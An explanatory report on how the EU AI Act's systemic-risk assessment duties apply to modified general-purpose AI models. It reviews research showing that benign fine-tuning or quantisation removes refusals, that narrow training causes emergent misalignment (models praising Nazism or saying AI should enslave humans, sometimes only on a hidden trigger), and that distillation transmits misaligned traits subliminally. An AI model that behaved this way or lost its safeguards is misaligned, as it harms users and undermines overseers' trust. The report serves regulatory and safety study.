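# Redoing systemic risk assessments for modified general-purpose AI models

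## What is a systemic risk assessment, and what counts as modifying a model?

In a systemic risk assessment, the developer of a very capable AI model works out what large-scale harm the model could cause and decides whether that risk is acceptable. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has required these assessments for the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. After a model is released, its developer may keep training it, customers may connect it to new tools, and other companies may download and modify it. After any such change, the earlier assessment may no longer describe the model people are using.

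Suppose that a software company downloads an openly released model, trains it further on years of vulnerability reports and working exploit code, and sells the result to security teams as an assistant. Before release, the original developer's testers had found that the model could explain known software flaws but rarely found new ones, and that it refused most requests to write an attack. They judged the risk of cyber-attacks acceptable based on those two findings. The company then trained the model to be better at finding flaws, so the first finding is out of date. The second may be too, since the new training data include the kind of code the model usually refused to write. Nobody has checked whether either finding holds for the new model. The original developer has never seen it, and the company may not have the original tests.

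### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, handles many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough threshold. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's actual abilities take precedence over this threshold, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

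Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

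The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models. Such a model is a systemic-risk model unless its provider gives the Commission convincing evidence otherwise. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption because, in its view, a model restrained by filters still poses the risk and its provider still has to manage it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

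The compute count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. It excludes testing, and it also excludes the compute that went into a "parent" model whose outputs another model learns to imitate. This second omission matters for modified models because a small model can learn a good deal from a much larger one without the larger model's FLOP being added to its count.

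Providers of systemic-risk models have four duties under Article 55(1), beyond those that apply to every general-purpose model. As the European Commission explains them in its published answers to common questions, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
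- track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

### Which texts bind, and from when

Unlike the Act, the Guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission is the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models and will base its enforcement on its interpretation in the Guidelines, so a company that departs from them risks having to defend its own interpretation in court.

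The Act states the four duties in a few lines. Most of the working detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic-risk models. Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although adherence is not conclusive evidence. Those that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, so in practice the Code is the reference point for them too. The Code is a stopgap until harmonised European standards exist. Following those standards will give providers a legal presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not.

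The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to mitigate a risk or recall a model, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

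The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, it did not roll back any rules that already applied. The definitions of a general-purpose model and of systemic risk are also unchanged in the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke compiled in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

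### The full assessment in outline

Four risks are compulsory subjects for every provider that follows the Code:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials, for instance by making the task feasible for people with less skill.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably steer, alter or switch off the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
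- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The list is a minimum, so the provider must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights.

The assessment itself runs in four steps.

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model and develops scenarios of how each might come about.
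2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the route to harm and estimating the risk.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it has set out in its own safety framework.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safety or security measures and assesses the risks again from the first step.

A provider that follows the Code completes this full assessment at least once before it places a model on the market, and repeats it later under certain conditions. It reports the outcome in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Between full assessments, it runs lighter-touch evaluations, often automated, at points it has chosen in advance. When it repeats a full assessment, the provider may keep the parts of an earlier one that are "still appropriate", though the main difficulty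 with a modified model is determining which parts those are.

The Code also helps with this by grouping the sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, propensities are what it tends to do, and affordances are what its tools, access and setting allow it to do. In the example of the security assistant, skill at finding flaws is a capability and readiness to write an attack is a propensity. If a customer connects the assistant to a live network, that connection is an affordance. The original developer and the company that did the extra training may both be unaware of it.

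### Model, version and system

An AI model is, roughly, the trained network, which consists of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the code that runs them. An AI system is the working product around the model. Article 3(1) describes it as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is a component.

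Article 55 applies to the model, even after someone builds it into a system. Under the Code, the assessment covers the model's weights and also takes account of the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. A change to the system can therefore undermine the assessment even if the model itself is unchanged.

The European Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release, even though an engineer might call two sets of weights two models. An upgrade by the original provider is therefore a version of the same model, and the duty to assess continues without a break. If another party makes the change, the result may count as a new model with a new provider. The Commission's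 indicative test is whether the change took more than a third of the original training compute. The same further training on exploit code could therefore produce a new version if the original provider did it, or a new model if another company did, although the risk would be identical.

The Code uses "model" in two ways, depending on the task. When a provider assesses risk, the word covers all the versions that together make up the risk. Those include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use, so a provider cannot assess only its safest release. When a provider compares two models, the word means one specific version of each. A claim that a new release is "no riskier than the old model" is incomplete unless the provider names the old version and its safeguards.

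### Kinds of modification

The Act has no list of modifications. The table below sorts the common ones by what they touch.

| What changes | Technique | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Fine-tuning | Continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples |
| | Reinforcement learning | Lets the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights towards attempts that score well |
| | Distillation | Trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another |
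| | Merging | Combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them |
| | Pruning | Removes weights or whole components that contribute little |
| | Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory |
| | Unlearning | Tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities |
| What surrounds the weights | Tools | Lets the model search, run code or operate other software |
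| | System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request |
| | Scaffolding | Adds software that splits a task into steps and calls the model repeatedly |
| | Inference compute | Lets the model use more computation for each answer |
| | Filters | Changes or removes the software that screens requests and answers |
| Neither behaviour nor setting | File format | Saves the same weights in a different kind of file |
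| | Hardware | Runs the same weights on different chips |

The table does not rank changes from dangerous to harmless. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), lists agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that can unlock new capabilities, though neither involves any training. Not every change to the weights adds capabilities. Developers usually quantise a model to make it cheaper to run, and they use unlearning to remove capabilities.

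The bottom two rows are safe only if the description is accurate. Converting a file often involves rounding the weights, which is quantisation. New chips may simply reproduce the old outputs at lower cost, but they may also let an operator run the model much faster or run thousands of copies at once. The Code lists both computational power and scalability among the potential sources of systemic risk.

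Some changes don't alter the model itself. CERRE lists organisational changes separately, such as a new arrangement for human oversight or a transfer of control from one company to another. A change in how a provider releases a model also belongs here. If a provider has offered a model only through its own servers and then publishes the weights, the weights are the same as before, but the provider can no longer rely on safeguards that ran on those servers.

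### "Substantial modification" applies to high-risk systems

The Act has a term for a change large enough to require a new assessment, but it belongs to the rules for high-risk AI systems, not those for general-purpose models. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets those requirements. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If an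 outside party made the change, that party becomes the system's provider.

CERRE illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer reconfigures it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes probably qualify, because the vendor's assessment covered none of them.

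The test relies on a baseline, which is an earlier assessment tied to a stated purpose. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack one, so the concept fits them poorly. The same reasoning applies to the underlying models, because their providers have no single intended purpose to depart from. When an outside party modifies a general-purpose model, the European Commission therefore asks whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Both tests derive from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a sufficiently altered product may count as a new one.

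One update can fall under both sets of rules. If the vendor in the recruitment example replaced the general-purpose model inside its product with a newer version, it would have to determine whether it had substantially modified a high-risk system. If the model carries systemic risk, its provider must separately assess the new version, whatever the vendor concludes. The provider's duty already applies, while the high-risk rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

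## How can a modification change a model's risks?

A modification can make a model more capable, weaken its safeguards or change how it tends to behave. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses the first two effects and points out that both can be unintentional, since a skill a company adds for legitimate work may also help an attacker. Changes in behaviour are harder to foresee. Since 2025, researchers have found that training a model on one narrow task can alter its answers on unrelated subjects, and that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

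### What further training adds to capability

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of how much a model can gain after its main training run in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and generating training data. To compare these techniques, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. On some tasks, an enhanced model trained with 10^25 FLOP might therefore perform like an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

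The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated both figures, but they are for models from 2023 and earlier. They also combine results from techniques that help with quite different tasks, so a fivefold gain on every task is unlikely.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives newer evidence on which skills further training improves. It uses the scores of about 7,000 versions of language models, released between 2022 and 2026, on six benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimates a ceiling, the score that only the top 2% of further-trained models exceed, and compares it with the scores of models that had only been pre-trained. The pre-trained models were already close to the ceiling on a test of knowledge, but well below it on hard maths problems and on following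 instructions. Further training therefore seems to make models much better at using their knowledge while adding little to it.

The ceiling for maths also kept rising from one period to the next at the same level of pre-training compute, while the ceilings for four of the other five benchmarks were fairly stable. An estimate of what a modifier could achieve with a given model can therefore become outdated as training methods improve, even if the model does not change. However, the study is observational and relates scores only to pre-training compute, so it does not show how much later training was needed to reach those scores.

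The compute needed to improve a model through further training seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested AI agents that carried out the further training of models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, scores rose by 51.8 points as the agents used the first half of their budget of tokens (words or parts of words), and by only 9.8 points during the second half. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On harder tasks, scores levelled off because the agents kept refining their initial strategy. The study measured the agents' tokens rather than the training compute, and school maths is very different from exploit code, so the results are only a rough guide to what the security company in the earlier example would gain from its specialist data.

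### Gains without any training

A customer can also get more from a model by letting it work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Without changing the weights, they gave six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than testers usually allow. Each model could submit an answer repeatedly, and when its working memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on.

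| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
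| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already use large budgets for them. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, because a model received credit if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the runs, the model also learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. An attacker often gets this feedback, because it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked, but a user with a difficult medical question does not.

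Cyber-attack skills were among those that kept improving with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues reused results from 71 hacking exercises in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On most of the benchmarks, newer models also scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each new generation by more than the last. An original provider that tested with a small budget could have judged the risk correctly for most customers but underestimated it for one who pays for a hundred times as many tokens.

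*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving as its budget grew, but after a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens added less than the one before. Beyond that point, using extra tokens for several independent attempts was more efficient than using them for one longer attempt.

Better scaffolding can also make a model more capable. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,900 items with and without added scaffolds. The scaffolds raised its accuracy, and those designed by a stronger model raised it more than those GPT-5.4-mini designed for itself. This suggests that a modifier can pass on some of a stronger model's ability without changing any weights. However, the best scaffolds exploited regularities in the test, so part of the gain may not carry over to other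 work.

It is also hard to tell whether a scaffold improves results through good design or extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, and found that they ranked in the same order by score as by cost. The extra computation may have caused the higher scores, but a more successful agent also reaches later levels and so costs more to run. The source of the improvement matters less for risk assessment than for engineering, because the modified system can do more in either case.

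### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can accidentally undo part of this work. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The data contained nothing harmful, but both models became substantially less safe. Training on harmful examples reduced safety more. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists five earlier studies, the first from 2023, that found that models became less safe after training on ordinary instruction-following data.

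How many of its refusals a model loses depends heavily on which harmless examples a modifier uses. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models that process sound, and the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That is a worst case, because they selected benign recordings for their proximity to harmful content instead of using a typical customer's data. The result shows that a dataset with nothing objectionable in it can remove most of a model's refusals, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

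Researchers have proposed several explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* summarises work suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so a little further training can overwrite it. Models may also tend to drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training did. The similarity between the new data and the original safety data also seems to matter.

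*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes instead that benign fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal. The experiments on audio models fit this explanation well, since those models could still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer refused them. If this explanation is right, it would also explain why developers can often restore refusals afterwards. Developers may also be able to prevent the disruption. The method proposed in *RefusalGuard* protects the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning, and it preserved much more safety while the models still did well at maths.

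Williams and colleagues note that a modifier can also override refusals deliberately, and that the danger is greater when the weights are public.

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than any systemic-risk model, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain. Still, the original provider's refusal tests are weak evidence that a fine-tuned version will refuse harmful requests, especially if it was trained on exploit code, as the security company's model was.

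### Emergent misalignment

A loss of refusals affects what a model does when someone asks for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also change its answers to innocent questions.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give violent or illegal advice, praise Nazi ideology and claim that AI should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming. A second model, used as a judge, rated 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in February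 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

They then varied the training data to find the cause. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. They concluded that what a model learns depends less on the code itself than on the apparent intention behind the answers, such as whether the flaws are hidden from the user or requested. This is mildly reassuring for the security company, whose customers will ask for exploits openly, as long as the training examples make that context clear.

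Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. The misaligned models had been trained on insecure code and usually still refused such requests, so a modifier that repeated only the original provider's refusal tests could miss emergent misalignment.

Other tests could also miss the misalignment, because misaligned answers were more common when the questions resembled the training data in format, such as when the model had to reply in code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that behaved badly only when a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the request. Stopping the training early would not easily fix this, because the model's skill at the task and its misalignment did not develop in separate stages.

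The leading explanation for why narrow training can cause broad misalignment is that a model already contains something like a harmful character, learned in pre-training, and that the narrow training strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. The explanation would also account for how 6,000 examples of code could have such wide effects, since the training would only have to amplify something already present.

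Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this apparent improvement came from differences in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could shift models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

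Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These models barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the change, rather than fine-tuning itself.

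Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in more capable models. About 50% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from weaker recent models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between misalignment and size. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested, had the second-highest rate of misalignment, while two models of around 30 billion parameters had some of the lowest. Each study covers only a few model families, and size is a crude measure of capability, so neither study can establish whether more capable models become more misaligned.

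The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B also needs careful interpretation. Domingues and colleagues trained a small add-on to each model instead of training all its weights. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the add-on left much of the model's internal machinery unchanged, so a different fine-tuning method might have had more effect. At the other end of the ranking, Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The team also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

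A clean score on a few well-known questions is poor evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original research. However, the wider test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

It is unclear how often commercial fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment. Most of the experiments use datasets that researchers filled with bad advice or bad code, much of it synthetic. According to Betley and colleagues, one follow-up study found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. A few careless answers in a company's training data probably pose less risk than the headline figures suggest.

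### Traits that pass through distillation

Many modifiers train on text written by another model because it is cheaper than hiring people to write it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that such text can pass on the first model's traits even when its content is unrelated to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out everything except the numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher showed no such change.

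The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait, misalignment, using as the teacher a version of GPT-4.1 that they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10% of the student's answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct ones with no sign of misalignment, the figure was about 8%, against less than 1% for the controls. They had worded the test questions to resemble the training data, which may have raised both rates.

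A theorem in the paper gives a partial explanation. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, *d*. For small changes, a matrix *J* converts a change in weights into a change in outputs, so the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts shift by *Jd*. If the student learns to match those outputs by minimising the squared error, its weights move in the direction *JᵀJd*. The inner product of this direction with *d* is the squared length of *Jd*, which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to the teacher's step, whatever the prompts are about. The argument covers only one small step from a shared starting point, while real training takes many steps.

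In the number experiments, traits passed between copies of the same model but generally not between different models, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. Data from an unrelated model is still not necessarily safe for a modifier to use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

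Researchers disagree about which features of the data carry the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two candidates. One is "token entanglement", in which making a model more likely to produce one word also makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated tokens. The other is "divergence tokens", the rare points in a text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. The paper also cites evidence that traits can survive faithful paraphrasing of the data, even when the data contradict the trait.

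The effect has been reproduced, but it varies by model and trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma3-4B and hardly at all in Ministral-8B. After training on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, up from about 0.06%. But when the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the same procedure made Qwen less likely to name that animal. A simple classifier could barely distinguish one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so nobody would have spotted the problem by inspecting the data.

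The training also had side effects. Qwen declined to name a favourite politician in 20–25% of cases before the training and less often afterwards. When it was trained on the animal data, the share of its answers that properly addressed the question fell from about 99% to about 50%.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight of the new tasks it tested, but the strength varied widely. When the teacher's task was to summarise text, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits tend to transfer together, and cites two other 2026 studies that found the effect brittle.

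A modifier might generate training data with an earlier version of the same model that has a flaw nobody has noticed. Removing the offensive examples from that data may not be enough to keep the modified model from picking up the flaw. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

### Quantisation, merging and unlearning

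Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can affect safety even when it makes the model only slightly less accurate, though the model's behaviour may often stay much the same. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews the evidence on two approaches. Safety tends to suffer when the developer includes the rounding in the training process. The results are mixed when the developer rounds the weights of a finished model. Moderate rounding may make the model harder to trick into harmful answers, while extreme rounding may make it easier.

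Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, can make the model less safe in ways that standard checks miss. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) applied four quantisation techniques to two models at three levels of precision, had people rate the answers, and found that the quantised models behaved unsafely under rigorous testing. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) helps to explain why standard checks can miss this. Quantisation methods are usually designed to reproduce the original model's numerical outputs, and developers often judge the result by how well the model still predicts text. A model can do well on that measure even if it refuses fewer harmful requests. The paper also cites vulnerabilities that lay dormant at full precision and appeared only when the weights were reduced to four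 bits each.

Unlearning can lower risk, but its effects may not last. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites an experiment in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that researchers had made them unlearn. Other unlearning methods may hold up better. Still, a provider might rely on unlearning to judge a biological risk acceptable, and a customer might then undo it by quantising the model, a routine way to save memory. The provider's test results, though correct for the model it released, would not apply to the customer's version.

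None of these studies covers merging, so its effects must partly be inferred. A merged model has weights that nobody has tested, even if each parent model passed its own assessment. It may gain one parent's skill at finding software flaws but lose the other's refusals when the weights are averaged. It could also lose the skill and keep the refusals, which would make it less dangerous than either parent. Finding out which has happened requires testing the merged model directly, because the parents' results do not show it.

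### Do compute, data or intention predict the change?

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its risks change. A larger token budget or a better scaffold uses no training compute, and fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute uses about one thirty-third of the Commission's indicative threshold for a new provider. Yet changes of this size can add about 12 points on a difficult benchmark or remove many of a model's refusals. A small compute budget offers some reassurance about certain capabilities, but not about safeguards or behaviour. The findings of Zhang, Jin and colleagues suggest that further training does little for a model that lacks the underlying knowledge, so a modifier with a small budget probably cannot bring a weak model to the level of a leading expert in virology.

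The content of the training data is a better guide to how a modification changes risk. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, training on bad answers caused large shifts in several models, while training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost none. A modifier should therefore check its data, but data that looks harmless can still increase risk. Training on school maths problems can weaken a model's refusals, and numbers generated by a misaligned model can transmit its misalignment even after filtering. An assessor also needs to know which model generated the data and what requests the examples were answering.

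A modifier's intention predicts even less, because the effect of training depends on the data, not on why the modifier chose them. Someone who sets out to remove a model's safeguards will probably succeed, but good intentions don't show that the safeguards will remain intact. The researchers who weakened refusals with GSM8K used data that any developer might choose to improve a model's maths.

The effect of a modification depends heavily on the model. The same 13 datasets had a large effect on one model and almost none on another, and a model that resists one problem may still be susceptible to a different one. An older Ministral model hardly responded to subliminal learning, while a newer one from the same family was the most susceptible to emergent misalignment. Early evidence suggests that developers could predict such differences. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff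 and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This may eventually help modifiers decide which risks to examine first. For now, they have to test the modified model itself, including on subjects far from its training data.

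## Who must assess a modified model?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the model's risks, but after a modification it may be unclear who the provider is. That depends on who made the change and, if an outside party made it, on how significant the change is.

### Changes by the original provider

When the original provider upgrades a model, the upgrade is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's existing duty to assess systemic risks continues. The European Commission interprets "model" this broadly because developers distil, quantise and merge models as they work, which makes it hard to tell one model from the next.

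There is no compute threshold for these changes. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the test of a third of the original training compute applies only to downstream actors. An original provider could spend more compute on reinforcement learning than it had spent on pre-training and, in the Commission's view, still have the same model. It would still have to assess that model continuously. The Commission expects ongoing measures, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. A second large pre-training run would presumably start a new model with its own lifecycle.

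Hiring a contractor doesn't change who is responsible. If the original provider pays another company to fine-tune its model, the result is still part of the same lifecycle. If a bank pays a consultancy to modify a downloaded model and then releases the result under its own name, the bank, not the consultancy, may become a provider.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Recital 97 of the Act recognises that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new models, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission also gives an indicative criterion, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

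Some modifiers cannot be expected to know the original figure and have no way to estimate it. They use a substitute threshold:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, if the original is a systemic-risk model;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, and justifies each of the modifier's duties on that basis. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know about such a change, so the modifier has to document it. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, so it needs a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risk, so the modifier has to assess it.

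For an ordinary general-purpose model, these duties cover only the modification. The modifier documents what it changed and summarises only the data it added. Modifiers of systemic-risk models also take on the duties in Article 55, including risk assessment.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the rule as more clear-cut than the Guidelines do. It states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. In the Guidelines, the compute figure is only an indication of a significant change, and each case still needs its own assessment. If a modifier uses little compute but greatly alters the risks, the FAQ suggests that it is not a provider, while the Commission could rely on the Guidelines to argue that it is.

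A company can also become a provider without modifying anything. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market from the distribution and use of its model, but another company builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU. The European Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider.

### Working out the threshold

Let *O* be the training compute of the original model and *M* the compute used for the modification. The modifier meets the criterion when *M* > *O*/3, which means the modification accounts for more than a quarter of the finished model's total compute. The threshold depends heavily on whether the modifier knows *O*.

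| Training compute of the original (FLOP) | Threshold if known or estimable | Threshold if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (not a systemic-risk model) | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10 |
| 5 × 10^25 (systemic-risk model) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 |
| 5 × 10^26 (systemic-risk model) | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 |

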